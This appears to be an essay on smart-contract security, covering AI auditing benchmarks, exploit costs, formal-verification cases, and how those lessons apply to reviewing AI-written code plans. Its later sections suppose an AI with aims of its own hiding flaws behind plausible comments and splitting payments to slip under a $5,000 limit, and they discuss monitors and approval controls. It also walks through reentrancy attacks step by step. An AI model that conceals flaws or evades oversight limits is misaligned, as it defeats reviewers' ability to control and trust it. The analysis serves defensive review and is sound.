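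One remedy for false alarms is to require a working demonstration with every report. When the researchers who had altered the contracts required this, the model raised fewer false alarms but also caught fewer real mistakes. Trail of Bits' report of a rounding problem at Balancer would not have met this requirement, because the firm couldn't determine whether anyone could exploit the problem.

The same study suggests that some tests measure familiarity with common code more than an understanding of what the contract is for. When the researchers compared altered contracts with models of their intended behaviour, they caught 94.3% of ordinary mistakes, such as a missing restriction on who may call a function. But models written from the functions' names alone, without the contract's description, still caught 87.5%. A reviewer can guess that only the owner should be able to call a function named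 "withdrawFees", but a rule particular to one project is much harder to guess.

Another problem with EVMbench is that the models may have been trained on the audit reports for its code. By Peng and colleagues' count, about 36 of its 40 sets of code come from contests that ended before August 2025. OpenZeppelin (2026) makes the same criticism. But memory can't explain all of Claude Opus 4.6's success, because the model found 65% of the new flaws, which can't have been in its training data. Comparing this with its 47.5% score on EVMbench doesn't show how much memory helped, because each new attack involved a single flaw and many were fairly simple, while EVMbench often had several flaws in a larger project.

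Some of EVMbench's answers also seem to be wrong. OpenZeppelin reviewed the newest part and judged that at least four of the flaws listed as serious could not be exploited. In one of them, a trader was said to be able to cancel an order twice and get two refunds. But the first cancellation erases the trader's address from the order, and the contract rejects a cancellation if the address is missing. An agent that correctly called this code safe would lose a point. OpenZeppelin has an interest in the result because it is developing its own AI tools, but anyone can check its reasoning against the code.

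### Whether cheap review favours defenders or attackers

In Xiao and colleagues' scan, running GPT-5 on one contract cost $1.22 on average. This favours defenders, because a developer can buy that review before launch, when repairs are still easy. An attacker who doesn't know which contracts are faulty has to scan many of them, and the scan cost $1,738 for each flaw the model found. Xiao and colleagues published their test partly so that developers could use it on their own code, and OpenAI has promised $10 million in credits for defensive security work.

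The average flaw was worth $1,847, so even an untargeted search made a profit of $109 per flaw after costs. Xiao and colleagues expect costs to fall and the time between launch and theft to shrink. They also found that the amount the models stole in simulation had doubled every 1.3 months over the previous year. Two contracts accounted for 92% of the value in the later attacks, which makes that trend less reliable. But the share of contracts from the later attacks that agents could exploit also rose, from 2% to 56% in a year.

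Finding a flaw doesn't always help the defender. Xiao and colleagues' agents found new flaws in two contracts, but the researchers couldn't reach the developers of either. An anonymous volunteer rescued the money in one. Four days after the agents found the flaw in the other, an attacker discovered it independently and took about $1,000. Even a developer who learns of a flaw may be unable to repair it. Of the 541 robbed contracts that Huang and colleagues collected, 388 had no proxy that would let developers replace the code.

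Cheap review therefore probably helps defenders most with new code and attackers most with old contracts that nobody can change. A developer can scan a contract with the best model available on launch day, but attackers can scan the same code later with better models. If the contract is upgradeable and someone keeps scanning it, the defender can also use each new model to find and fix bugs, but nobody does this for abandoned contracts.

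Peng and colleagues recommend that agents search for common mistakes while people supply knowledge of the particular project. EVMbench's results support this. GPT-5.2's score on exploiting flaws rose from 62.5% without help to 95.8% with detailed hints. But the people who wrote the hints already knew the answers, and an auditor who misses the same flaw as the model can't give such hints.

### Stopping attacks without blocking honest users

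Huang and colleagues tested whether agents could repair contracts to stop an attack without blocking legitimate users. They used 94 upgradeable contracts with published source code. After an agent changed a contract's code, they replayed the original attack, which had to fail, and earlier transactions by legitimate users, which had to succeed.

| Model | Attack stopped | Attack stopped and legitimate transactions still worked |
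|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 47.9% | 23.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 46.8% | 21.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.4% | 18.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.9% | 1.1% |

Gemini stopped 93 of the 94 attacks, but only one of its repairs also let legitimate transactions through. The easiest way to stop a theft is to make the attacked function fail for everyone. GPT-5.5 stopped 45 attacks, and 23 of those repairs also blocked legitimate transactions.

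A check that runs with every transaction, such as Euler's rule against making a healthy account open to liquidation, involves the same trade-off. A developer can test such a rule by replaying past thefts to see how many it stops and ordinary transactions to see how many it blocks. Deciding which rules to write is harder. Chaliasos and colleagues estimate that tools that test human-written conditions could have prevented up to 47 of the 127 attacks they studied, but the researchers didn't write the conditions.

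A replay tests a repair only against an attack that has already happened. Suppose Euler's developers had responded to the theft by rejecting any donation above 10,000 WETH. A replay of the attack would fail, because the attacker donated 69,650 WETH at once, and ordinary small donations would still work. The repair would pass both tests, but the attacker could get around the limit by making seven donations of 9,950 WETH.

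## What mathematical proof covers and what it leaves out

Unlike a replay, a proof covers all the inputs a contract could receive, so it can rule out every attack of a certain kind, including ones nobody has thought of. But someone has to write down the property to prove, and the proof applies to a model of the contract and its surroundings, which may be inaccurate.

The work starts with a specification of the property to be proved, such as an invariant. A person or a tool then models the program in formulas, along with who may call it, what other contracts may do, and how the blockchain executes instructions. Finally, a computer establishes that the property holds in this model for every input. It may use a solver, which searches for counterexamples automatically, or a proof assistant, which checks each step of an argument written by a person.

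### A proof about a token, and a theft it allows

A token contract keeps a table of balances and a figure for the total supply. The invariant is that the balances add up to the total supply. Holders move tokens with this function:

```
function transfer(recipient, amount):
    require balance[caller] >= amount
    balance[caller] = balance[caller] - amount
    balance[recipient] = balance[recipient] + amount
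```

Suppose the invariant holds before a transfer. If the caller has too few tokens, the function fails and nothing changes. If the caller has enough and sends them to someone else, the caller's balance falls by the amount and the recipient's rises by the same amount, so the sum of the balances stays the same. If the caller is also the recipient, the function subtracts the amount from the caller's balance and adds it back, so the sum is again unchanged. A transfer never changes the total supply, so the invariant still holds afterwards.

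Developers can easily forget that people can send tokens to themselves. If a developer had saved both balances at the start and calculated the new ones from those figures, a holder who sent her 10 tokens to herself would end up with 20. An attempt to prove the invariant would fail in this case and expose the bug.

If the invariant holds at launch and every function preserves it, it holds in every state the contract can reach. Using $T$ again for the function that turns a state $s$ and a transaction $tx$ into the next state, and $I(s)$ for "the invariant holds in $s$", the second condition is

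$$I(s) \Rightarrow I(T(s, tx)) \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } tx$$

A solver looks for a state and a transaction that break this rule. Certora, whose prover works this way, lists three possible outcomes: a proof, a counterexample or a timeout. Multiplication is a common cause of timeouts. In *Formal Verification and Incentive Simulation as Necessary Complements in Smart Contract Security*, Erins (2019) estimates that multiplying two of Ethereum's 256-bit numbers takes about 65,000 yes-or-no variables. Analysing one function with four multiplications took him seven hours on a 2013 laptop.

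Suppose there are 1,000 tokens, each worth one ether. A shop contract holds 900 of them and sells them at whatever price its oracle reports. The oracle wrongly reports a price of 0.01 ether, and an attacker buys all 900 tokens for 9 ether.

| | Shop | Attacker | Others | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 900 | 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| After | 0 | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

The shop has lost 891 ether, but the invariant still holds because the theft was an ordinary transfer, which the proof guarantees creates no tokens. Proving that every buyer pays the oracle's price wouldn't have helped either, because the attacker paid it. The shop needed a guarantee that it never sells tokens for far less than they are worth, but the contract's only information about their worth comes from the oracle. Any proof of that property would have to assume that the oracle is right.

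### Properties that are missing, wrong or empty

Certora's proofs about Balancer had a similar gap, because they covered the number of shares but not what a share was worth. MakerDAO's developers had the right property in mind but wrongly believed it always held.

MakerDAO issues DAI, a token meant to be worth a dollar, as loans against collateral. Its developers believed that the total DAI always equalled the borrowers' debts plus any bad debt the system had to bear. They had known this equation since 2018 and thought it could be proved mathematically. In *When Invariants Aren't*, Barry and Kirstein describe their attempt to prove it with Certora's prover.

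The contract stores a fixed amount for each borrower and one rate for each type of collateral, and multiplies the two to get the borrower's debt. This way it doesn't have to update every borrower's debt as interest builds up. A borrower with a stored amount of 100 and a rate of 1.05 owes 105 DAI. A function called "init" prepares a new type of collateral by setting its rate from 0 to 1. The prover found that the equation breaks if someone calls "init" for a type that already has loans but has a rate of 0.

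The prover considers any state that satisfies the equation, even one the contract can never reach, so MakerDAO's engineers had to check whether this could really happen, and they found a way. Suppose borrowers owe 100 DAI at a rate of 1. MakerDAO's governance can use another function, "fold", to lower the rate to 0, which cancels the debts and removes the same amount of DAI. Calling "init" then puts the rate back to 1, so the borrowers owe 100 DAI again even though that DAI no longer exists.

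No money was at risk, because only governance and trusted contracts could call these functions. But the equation held only under a condition that nobody had noticed for about four years. By May 2022, the system backed roughly $6.5 billion of DAI.

Even a successful proof would have shown less than its name suggested, because the specification compared only the contract's running totals, including one for all DAI. To prove the full equation, Barry and Kirstein would also have had to show that this total matched the sum of the holders' actual balances.

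A property can also be true only because no case could violate it. "After this function runs, the debts are correct" is true of a function that always fails, because the function never finishes. Certora's prover warns users about such cases, and Barry and Kirstein excluded one function that would have triggered the warning. Contradictory assumptions have the same effect. If a specification assumes that a balance is both above and below 100, no state meets both conditions, so the solver can't find a counterexample to any property.

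Trail of Bits' *Why fuzzing over formal verification?* (2024) questions how much credit proof deserves for the DAI discovery. The firm used a fuzzer, a program that tries many random inputs, and found the same bug within minutes on an ordinary laptop. It did the same with another bug whose discovery people had credited to formal verification. But Trail of Bits already knew which invariants to test, and a fuzzer that finds no bugs doesn't prove that there are none. The experiment suggests that much of the benefit comes from writing the invariant down, whichever tool then checks it.

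### Uniswap's assumption about tokens

Each pool in the first version of Uniswap held ether and one token, and kept the product of the two amounts constant. The firm Runtime Verification checked the mathematical model and the code, in what Uniswap's *Pool Liquidity* calls a "lightweight formal verification". According to Erins, the verification covered the functions for adding and removing money and for swapping ether for tokens, and assumed that the token's own contract was "well-behaved".

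Ethereum's token standard does not guarantee this, because it allows a token to call the sender's code in the middle of a transfer. ConsenSys Diligence's *Uniswap audit* (2019) describes how an attacker could use such a token to empty a pool. In its example, which leaves out fees, the attacker starts by selling 100 tokens. The pool calculates that it owes him 50 ether and then collects the tokens, which runs his code before the pool has sent the ether.

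| Step | Tokens in pool | Ether in pool |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 |
| Pool collects 100 tokens and still owes 50 ether | 200 | 100 |
| During the callback, attacker sells 200 more tokens | 400 | 50.0001 |
| Pool sends the 50 ether it owed | 400 | 0.0001 |
| Attacker buys tokens with about 0.1 ether | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The attacker paid in 300 tokens and about 0.1 ether, and took out 399.6 tokens and almost 100 ether. The pool used the correct formula each time, but during the callback it applied the formula to ether it already owed. The product of the pool's token and ether balances fell from 10,000 to 0.04.

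The token-swap function in this example isn't on Erins' list of verified functions. Verifying it under the same assumption about tokens would not have helped.

ConsenSys Diligence searched the tokens then trading on Uniswap and found no sizeable pool that an ordinary user could rob this way. It still recommended a lock and warned against adding such tokens. But anyone could open a pool for any token, so nothing enforced the assumption. OpenZeppelin's *Exploiting Uniswap from reentrancy to actual profit* later demonstrated a working attack, and a year after the audit an attacker robbed the imBTC pool.

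Programmers usually verify large systems piece by piece, relying on each piece's proof when they verify the next. *Rich Specifications for Ethereum Smart Contract Verification* (2021) explains that this doesn't work for smart contracts because many of the contracts they call come from strangers, some of whom may be thieves. Mismatched assumptions can also occur within a single project. Veridise's *Find out why MakerDAO chose us for crypto security* describes a check of a new version of MakerDAO's core contract that was written in another language. The check exposed a bug in which some arithmetic functions relied on different assumptions from the code that called them. The whole review took 14 person-months.

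### Proving the code that runs

People who want to become Ethereum validators lock ether in a deposit contract, which summarises all deposits in one short fingerprint. Recalculating the fingerprint from the full list for every deposit would cost too much gas, so the contract uses a shortcut that updates only the parts affected by the new deposit. Runtime Verification proved that the shortcut gives the same result as the full calculation, and then that the contract's bytecode implements the shortcut correctly.

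The attempt to prove the shortcut correct exposed a bug that reading the code had not. If the list became full, the contract would return the fingerprint of an empty list. The developers fixed this, although it could not happen in practice. Filling the list would take about 4.3 billion deposits of at least one ether each, which is far more ether than exists.

Checking the bytecode exposed bugs in the Vyper compiler. Runtime Verification's *End-to-End Formal Verification of Ethereum 2.0 Deposit Smart Contract* gives the example of a malformed deposit, 196 bytes long instead of 356. The source code contained three checks on the length of the data, but the compiled contract accepted the deposit and recorded garbage. The depositor would have lost the money. The developers added a checksum to make the contract reject such data. A proof about the source code alone could have missed the problem,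 just as readers of Curve's source code could not see that the compiler had broken the contract's lock.

Because of another compiler bug, the contract supplied a fixed amount of gas for certain calls. The amount was sufficient at the time, but if Ethereum increased the gas those calls required, every deposit would fail. Runtime Verification missed this at first because it had specified only how the contract should behave under the current gas rules. It identified the missing requirement only late in the work, after the contract's developers had reviewed the specification and discussed it with the firm.

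Modellers often leave out gas. CertiK's *ERC-20 Properties For Formal Verification* describes a token model that ignores gas consumption. This is reasonable for a proof that transfers create no tokens, because the network undoes any transfer that runs out of gas. The same simplification would have hidden the danger that the deposit contract might one day stop accepting deposits.

The verification took about seven person-weeks. The contract had roughly 100 lines of source code, while the specification of its bytecode had about 1,000. The proof applied only to that bytecode and covered single transactions. When the developers later rewrote the contract in Solidity, they needed a new proof, which is in *Deposit contract verification* (2020).

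### When a callback is harmless

Callbacks make proofs harder because outside code may run halfway through a function. In *Online Detection of Effectively Callback Free Objects with Applications to Smart Contracts*, Grossman, Abraham and colleagues (2018) showed that a verifier can ignore callbacks if the contract is "effectively callback-free". This means that every possible run with callbacks has the same effect on the contract as some run without callbacks that starts from the same state.

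A contract with the faulty withdrawal function from the section on The DAO fails the test. The contract holds 100 ether, and its records credit the attacker with 10. He calls back once during the payment, so he receives 20 ether, and the contract ends with 80 ether and a recorded balance of zero for him. Without callbacks, his first withdrawal would pay 10 ether and his next would pay nothing, so no sequence of separate withdrawals could leave the contract with less than 90.

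If the contract sets the balance to zero before it pays, an attacker who uses the callback to withdraw again gets nothing. This callback is harmless because the result is the same as if the attacker had finished the first withdrawal before trying again.

Once a contract has this property, a verifier can check it without examining other contracts. She assumes that each outside call may return any answer but can't change the contract's own records. Grossman and colleagues used this method to prove that the repaired contract's ether always matched its recorded balances.

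The program tests real transactions by comparing what each call read and wrote. In the theft, the callback can't move to a point before the first withdrawal, because both change the amount of ether in the contract. It can't move to a point after it either, because the first withdrawal ends by erasing the balance that the callback used. The program flags any transaction with a callback that can't move in either direction.

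They ran the program on Ethereum's entire history up to March 2017. Of 81,097,421 executions, 128,670 involved callbacks and only 3,315 failed the test. The DAO's contract accounted for 3,296 of the failures. In the following three months, callbacks became much more common, but only six of 15.3 million executions failed the test. The researchers counted ten false alarms in all, and the check slowed processing by less than 3.5%. It would have stopped the theft from The DAO if every computer on the network had enforced it.

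These results come from Ethereum's first two years, when contracts were simpler. The property also concerns only one contract's records. In the read-only attack on a pool's share price, the pool's final records are correct, but the lender that relied on the price loses money. The researchers' program might catch this attack because it also compares what each call reads, but a test of the pool's final records alone would not.

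### Why economic safety may not survive combination

A proof about a callback-free contract's records remains valid when strangers deploy new contracts, because only the contract's own functions can change those records. But a new contract may still give someone a way to make money at the users' expense.

Babel, Daian and colleagues (2021), in *Clockwork Finance*, measure this with "extractable value", the most that a player can gain from a given state $s$:

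$$EV(s) = \max\,(\text{player's money afterwards} - \text{player's money in } s)$$

The maximum is over all the blocks of transactions that the player could bring about. The researchers pay particular attention to whoever assembles the next block, since that player can insert transactions and choose their order. If adding a contract turns the state $s$ into $s'$, the contract combines safely, up to a tolerance $\varepsilon$, when

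$$EV(s') \leq (1 + \varepsilon) \times EV(s)$$

Even two copies of the same exchange can fail this test. Suppose a pool holds 100 tokens and 100 ether and charges no fees. A player with ether but no tokens can't profit from it, because buying tokens and selling them back returns what she paid. Someone then opens a second pool with the same code, holding 100 tokens and 200 ether. The player can now spend 20.7 ether on about 17.2 tokens in the first pool and sell them in the second for 29.3 ether, a profit of 8.6 ether. The extractable value has risen from zero, so no tolerance is large enough. Babel and colleagues prove that such a profit exists whenever the two pools' prices differ.

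Each pool kept the product of its token reserves constant throughout the trade. The trade took money from the people who had funded the pools, but it also brought the pools' prices closer together, which is useful, so extractable value includes more than theft.

To apply the definition to real contracts, the researchers built models of four services, including MakerDAO and two versions of Uniswap. For Uniswap, they reused Runtime Verification's proofs. Their program searches the possible orders of the waiting transactions in a block. Ten transactions can be ordered in 3.6 million ways, so the program skips orders that must give the same result as another, such as those that only rearrange swaps in unrelated pools. The models allow some things that the real contracts don't, so the program tests each profitable sequence on a copy of the blockchain and discards those that fail.

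Clockwork Finance found an average of $56 million a month in expected extractable value without being programmed with any attack strategies. Babel and colleagues call the method exhaustive, but that applies only to the contracts and transactions a user gives it. The program adds only transactions that fit the user's templates and can't create a new contract, so its upper limits on profit don't cover an attacker who deploys one. Each result also applies only to a particular state, so a combination of contracts that is safe while traders have little ether to spend may become unsafe when they have more.

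### Who writes the specification?

A prover's user has to supply the properties to be proved, but other programs can generate some of them. *An Automated Analyzer for Financial Security of Ethereum Smart Contracts* (2022) presents a tool that automatically generates and checks financial properties. The tool found 13 contracts with exploitable bugs, ten of which other automated tools had missed. Such a tool works best for rules that many contracts share.

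Language models could write both proofs and specifications. A proof assistant checks every step of a proof, so it rejects a wrong one whether a model or a person wrote it, but a specification has no comparable check. If a model misunderstands what the shop contract is for, it may write the specification "every buyer pays the oracle's price" and correctly prove that the contract meets it. A model that writes both the program and the specification may put the same misunderstanding into both.

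A specification that a model derives from the code may also add little to what the code already contains. In the test with altered contracts, function names were often enough to guess common rules, but a rule specific to one project has to come from that project's description.

Recent work has moved towards the economic properties that earlier proofs left out. *A Formal Approach to AMM Fee Mechanisms with Lean 4* (Dessalvi, Bartoletti and Lluch-Lafuente, 2026) uses a proof assistant to study trading fees on constant-product exchanges. Proofs about a model of an exchange apply to the deployed code only if someone also shows that the code matches the model.

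Certora (2026) wrote invariants for Suilend, a lender on the same blockchain as Cetus. They covered solvency, the health of customers' accounts and liquidation. Certora tested them across every operation, because a deposit that is safe alone may cause insolvency when combined with a liquidation. It found several subtle flaws, none of them critical.

### The case for proofs

Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* concedes that perfection is impossible but argues that formal verification can get "very close" to finding all bugs. Getting that close requires a definition of correctness that rules out everything people would call a bug. Such a definition is hard to write for a lender or an exchange, but it can be easy for a small function. The faulty overflow check at Cetus, for example, had to either report an overflow or return exactly the input multiplied by $2^{64}$. A solver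 would very probably have found a counterexample quickly, since the function contained only a comparison and a shift.

Certora (2025) makes a similar argument about rounding errors, which it says cost more than $100 million in two years and are hard for people to find but easy for provers. Certora sells this service, and its own proofs had not covered Balancer's rounding error. But the argument is sound where someone has stated the right property. A valid proof covers every possible amount, which a human reviewer can't do by hand, so it rules out that class of error in the modelled code.

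Defenders of formal verification also point out that most failures lie outside what anyone proved. This is true of the cases above, and about half of the losses Beyer studied came through people, keys, suppliers or governance, which a proof about a contract's code doesn't address. But when a proof is sound and its model is accurate, failures can only happen outside what was proved. The defence therefore shows that the method works, but not that a particular "formally verified" contract is safe to use.

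A user who wants to know what a proof covers has to read its list of properties and assumptions. This can be hard, since the specification for the deposit contract alone is 1,000 lines long, but some assumptions are easy to check. Before putting money into Uniswap's imBTC pool, users could have checked whether the token was "well-behaved" by looking for a callback in its transfer function. ConsenSys Diligence had already run this check automatically on every token then on the exchange.

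## Which lessons carry over to AI-written code plans

Less than three weeks after the theft from The DAO, Ethereum's creator argued in *Why Cryptoeconomics and X-Risk Researchers Should Listen to Each Other More* (Buterin, 2016) that smart contracts and AI safety had the same basic problem. Both try to control something complex and very clever with something simple that nobody can easily change later. In AI safety, the simple thing is the goal that people write for a capable system. An AI told to cure cancer might work out that the most reliable way is to kill everyone first. On a blockchain, the simple thing is the contract, and the complex, clever thing is the people who use it. The DAO's code allowed people to use the split function in a way its developers hadn't intended.

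Buterin didn't think anyone could prove in general that a system is honest, because human values are too complicated to write down. He thought people could prove narrower limits, such as that a contract can't take a certain action in less than seven days, or that its curators can block the action for 48 hours by flipping a switch. The seven-day limit is easier to prove than honesty because it can be defined using only a request, an action and a clock.

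The essay compares contracts with an AI's goals, so extending the comparison to programs that an AI submits for approval is an inference. The fit is imperfect because a deployed contract may stay the same for years, while a reviewer can reject a code plan and ask for another. The part about proofs carries over better. Checking that no one can be paid until tomorrow is about as easy in a code plan as in a contract, and checking that suppliers are treated fairly is just as hard.

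### Stating an intention more than once

By February 2026, Buterin was describing security as minimising the gap between what a user intends and what the system does, according to a post quoted in EtherWorld's *Vitalik's New Take on Security & Human Intent*. Crypto.news' *Vitalik Buterin offers new crypto security blueprint* reports that he wants users to state their intent in several overlapping ways, and the system to act only if these agree. BeInCrypto gives the example of transactions in which the user states the expected result as well as the action. ForkLog describes another, in which the user sees a simulation of the consequences before choosing "OK" or "Cancel".

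For the invoice plan, a manager could state separately that September's payments should total less than $60,000 and go only to existing suppliers. The company's software would then block an attempt to pay out $600,000, without the manager having to read the code. But these limits and the plan have to come from different sources, because an AI that misunderstood the job could write a plan, an expected total and a summary for the manager that all matched.

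In *Vitalik: What is the key to the next phase of Ethereum?*, Buterin (2026) makes a similar point about proofs. Ten programs for running Ethereum's contracts could be provably equivalent and all contain the same fatal flaw, though he thinks this is much less likely than a flaw in one of today's programs. He also describes a formally verified compiler that produced faulty instructions because its proof assumed that the next program would reject numbers that were too large.

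In his view, formal verification works best where the goal is much simpler than the program. Some code plans meet this condition. A plan to reorganise a million customer records might be long and complicated, but the requirement that no record goes missing is simple.

### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a much more ambitious use of proofs. (Dalrymple is davidad, who sketched the open agency architecture.) In this design, a verifier checks an AI system's output against a safety specification before the output can affect the world. The specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable, and the verifier uses a world model to predict the effects the output would have. The output goes ahead if the verifier can show that it meets the specification, or that the chance of a violation is below some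 limit.

"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades specifications from level 0, which is no specification, to level 7, which covers everything people might want in all contexts. Hand-written rules for limited properties are at level 3, and most proofs about contracts seem to belong there. Higher levels are difficult. A rule against harmful advice, for example, would require a detailed world model, because whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world.

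Dalrymple and colleagues also warn that a simple substitute for "harm" may work well until a capable system starts to optimise against it. The invoice plan's $5,000 limit could fail this way. It catches large payments as long as nobody tries to avoid it, but an AI that had learnt to avoid the manager's questions could split large bills into payments below the limit.

Sometimes an existing program can serve as the specification. One of the paper's examples is translating a program into another language, where the new version must give the same results as the old one and be free of certain kinds of vulnerability. This approach might have helped Cetus, because an attempt to prove that its overflow check on Sui was equivalent to the earlier one on Aptos would have failed because of the wrong bound. But a faithful translation of The DAO's contract would have preserved its bug.

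Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs are about symbols, not the world. Engineers used formal verification to show that bugs in the Perseverance rover's landing software wouldn't make the software fail. They proved nothing about the landing itself, or about a short circuit in the computer. One analysis that Dickson cites attributes about 20% of a Mars mission's risk of failure to software, so a perfect proof of the software would leave the other 80%. Beyer's loss figures for contracts also support Dickson's objection.

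Dickson also asks how anyone would know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. This is fairly easy to check for contracts, because anyone can compare the bytecode on the blockchain with the verified bytecode. A company can make the same comparison for a code plan on its own computers, but not for a payment service it reaches over the internet, which may change its software at any time.

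*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, written by one of the proposal's supporters, argues that a world model can be useful without being exact. For example, a model might specify only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. That bound can be correct even if nobody can predict the temperature, and if it is correct, a proof that allows for every value below 50 will hold in reality. In the comments, one reader called it "risible" to claim that such useful approximations are feasible, and another asked how anyone would build one for human psychology.

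Whether a reviewer of code plans can usefully assume the worst about outside parties probably depends on the plan. Suppose she assumes that a payment service may fail, answer late or send any number of notices. A well-written refund plan can be safe even then, so she can prove something useful without knowing how the service works. Assuming that any supplier may be a fraud is also cautious enough, but then no plan that pays suppliers will pass, so the job can't be done at all.

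The two sides are closer on short-term guarantees. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for a plan that is provably safe according to the world model. If the model has a chance of at most $\varepsilon$ of being wrong at each step, the plan will be safe for $n$ steps with a probability of at least

$$(1 - \varepsilon)^n$$

If each step has a 0.1% chance of error, the chance of finishing without one is 99% for 10 steps, 90% for 100 and 37% for 1,000. Dickson thinks guarantees about rough approximations over short periods are the best anyone can hope for. Such guarantees might be enough for a code plan that ends after ten steps, but not for a lender's contract, which has to be safe for years.

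Some of the disagreement is about how much the proposal promises. A commenter on Dickson's article complained that Dickson argued against a machine that could recognise any harmful DNA, when the proposal's examples include a machine that can't make certain listed pathogens. In another comment, a supporter of provable safety accepted most of Dickson's specific points but expected AI systems to become much better at mathematics. That seems to have happened. Hirai (2026), in *Your guide to formal verification when machines write Lean proofs*, describes formal verification as cheaper than ever because AI agents now write the proofs. He then asks, as Dickson did, how anyone knows that what they have proved corresponds to reality.

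### Contracts and code plans compared

Most of these writers discussed AI systems in general. The comparison in the table is an inference from the contract cases. It describes typical code plans, so there will be exceptions.

| | Smart contract | Code plan |
|---|---|---|
| Who can attack | Anyone, often anonymously | Mostly people who supply its data or break into services it uses |
| Who wrote it | Usually developers who want it to work | An AI system, possibly with aims of its own |
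| Reuse | The same code may run for years | Often runs once |
| Time for review | Typically a few weeks | Perhaps a few minutes |
| What it may call | Any other contract | Whatever its operator allows |
| Surroundings | Fixed rules, but changing prices and strangers' contracts | Websites, databases and people, with no common rules |
| Stopping and undoing | The network undoes failed transactions, but completed ones are nearly always final | The operator can stop it, but completed steps may be permanent |

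The operator's control over a plan is a large advantage. The attackers of Euler and Balancer chose the moment, the inputs and the order of the calls, which strangers can't normally do with a company's invoice plan. The reviewer of a contract also has to consider every state the contract could reach, while the reviewer of the invoice plan can look at the 30 invoices it will process. She can run the plan on a copy of the data and read the list of payments, but she then has to make sure nobody changes the data before the real run.

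The operator can also choose the language the AI writes its plans in. Hirai recommends languages that take a few pages to describe over those that take tens of thousands. A company could require its AI to write payment plans in a language whose only instructions are for looking up invoices, comparing numbers and requesting payments.

An AI-written plan is also easier to stop than a public smart contract. A company can stop its own program in seconds, without the validator votes that Sui needed, but someone has to notice the problem first.

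On the other side, a reviewer may have little time for each AI plan. If an AI submits 200 plans a day and she works eight hours, she has less than two and a half minutes for each. If one plan in 10,000 does serious harm and gets past her, that is about seven such plans a year. A plan that runs once also has no record of safe use and no bounty hunters looking at it. A record of use is imperfect evidence, as Balancer's four years show, but it does reveal the mistakes that ordinary use triggers.

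A hostile author would make flaws much harder to catch. Most of the contract flaws described earlier were honest mistakes, and several firms still missed them. An AI that wanted to hide a flaw could justify it in a comment that sounds as reasonable as the one beside Balancer's rounding error. Contract reviewers have some experience with hostile authors, for instance at Tornado Cash, but token holders had days or weeks to review a few proposals, while reviewers of AI plans might have minutes to review hundreds. Contracts provide little evidence of how often reviewers catch flaws that a skilled author has hidden.

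Code plans also lack the all-or-nothing rule that protects blockchain transactions. If a code plan fails after sending an email and paying a supplier, the failure doesn't undo either action.

Whether an AI's plan is easier to secure than a public smart contract depends mainly on what the operator allows it to do. A plan that can only issue refunds, from an account with $500 in it, is probably easier to secure than a public lending contract. If the AI has an administrator's password and open access to the internet, its plan loses most of these advantages and is still just as difficult to review.

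### A refund paid five times

The following example is invented. A shop owes a customer $40 for a returned order, and its AI system submits this plan:

```
function refund(order):
    amount = owed[order]
    if amount > 0:
        pay(order.customer, amount)
        owed[order] = 0
```

The shop uses an outside payment service, which sends a notice each time it accepts a payment. When a notice arrives, another of the shop's programs looks up the order and restarts the refund plan if the shop still owes money. The shop added this program because a payment sometimes covers only part of a debt.

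The first run finds a debt of $40 and pays it. The service sends its notice before it reports back to the plan, so the record still shows $40 when the notice arrives. The shop's program then starts a second run, which pays another $40, and the same thing happens three more times. The shop's computers allow only five copies of a plan at once, so the fifth notice doesn't start another run. All five runs then mark the debt as paid, and the customer has received $200.

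Each part would pass a separate review. The plan pays only the recorded debt. The service makes exactly the payments the shop requests, and the program that handles notices restarts a refund only when there is still a debt. A simulation would miss the problem if the test version of the payment service didn't send notices. A proof that no run pays more than the recorded debt would succeed, because this is true of all five runs. But the shop needs a proof that the payments on an order never add up to more than the original debt.

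| Change | Total paid | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Mark the debt as paid before calling the service | $40 | If the payment fails, the customer gets nothing |
| Refuse to start a refund while another run is working on the same order | $40 | A run that crashes may leave the order locked |
| Send the same reference number with every request for this refund, and have the service ignore repeats | $40 | The service has to support this |
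| Have a separate monitor refuse any payment above the original debt | $40 | The monitor needs its own record of debts and payments |
| Cap refunds at $100 per order | $80 | Larger refunds need a person's approval |
| Hold payments for a day so that staff can cancel repeats | $40 to $200 | Customers wait, and staff may not notice |
| Run only the exact code that the reviewer approved | $200 | Nobody had changed the code |

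If each run generated a new reference number, the service would treat them as five different refunds and pay all of them. A check placed just after the payment in the plan would also fail, because the first run doesn't reach that line until the other four have paid. The shop can reduce the drawback of the first change by marking the debt as "pending" before the payment and "paid" afterwards, and having someone investigate any refund that stays pending for more than a day.

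### Six rules and what they cost

Reviewing the plan together with everything it calls would have exposed the refund problem and helped with The DAO's repaired code. But this rule probably takes the most work to follow, and reviewers often can't follow it completely because companies rarely publish the code of their payment services. A reviewer can instead list the worst things each service might do and check the plan against those. Restricting which functions the plan can use reduces this work. A plan limited to three functions allows 243 sequences of five calls, compared with the millions that three whole contracts allowed.

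An approval can also cover exact code and settings, so that the company's computers refuse to run anything else. The only real burden is a new approval after every harmless update. This rule would have stopped the substitution at Tornado Cash, but not a mistake that the reviewers approved, like Compound's. A fixed program can also have open-ended effects. If one line carries out whatever next step a language model generates, the reviewer has approved the text of the plan but not its actions. The operator would have to forbid such lines or limit the model's output to options that the reviewer has seen.

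Reviewing again after changes matters most for plans that run repeatedly, since a later change elsewhere can make an approved line unsafe, as happened at Balancer. For a plan that runs once, it may be enough for the approval to expire after an hour or when the data changes. Repeated reviews are boring, though, and people who approve dozens of small changes may stop reading them. A company could have its AI build plans from parts that reviewers have already approved, so they have less to read each time. But the parts of the refund plan each looked fine and failed in combination, so reviewers would still have to study how the parts fit together.

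Checks that run while the plan executes, like Euler's liquidation rule, can catch what the reviewer missed. Dalrymple and colleagues want monitors that detect when the world model is wrong, and even a commenter who ridiculed their guarantees thought monitoring was an excellent idea. A code plan has no general way to undo its steps, so the check has to run before each payment, deletion or email.

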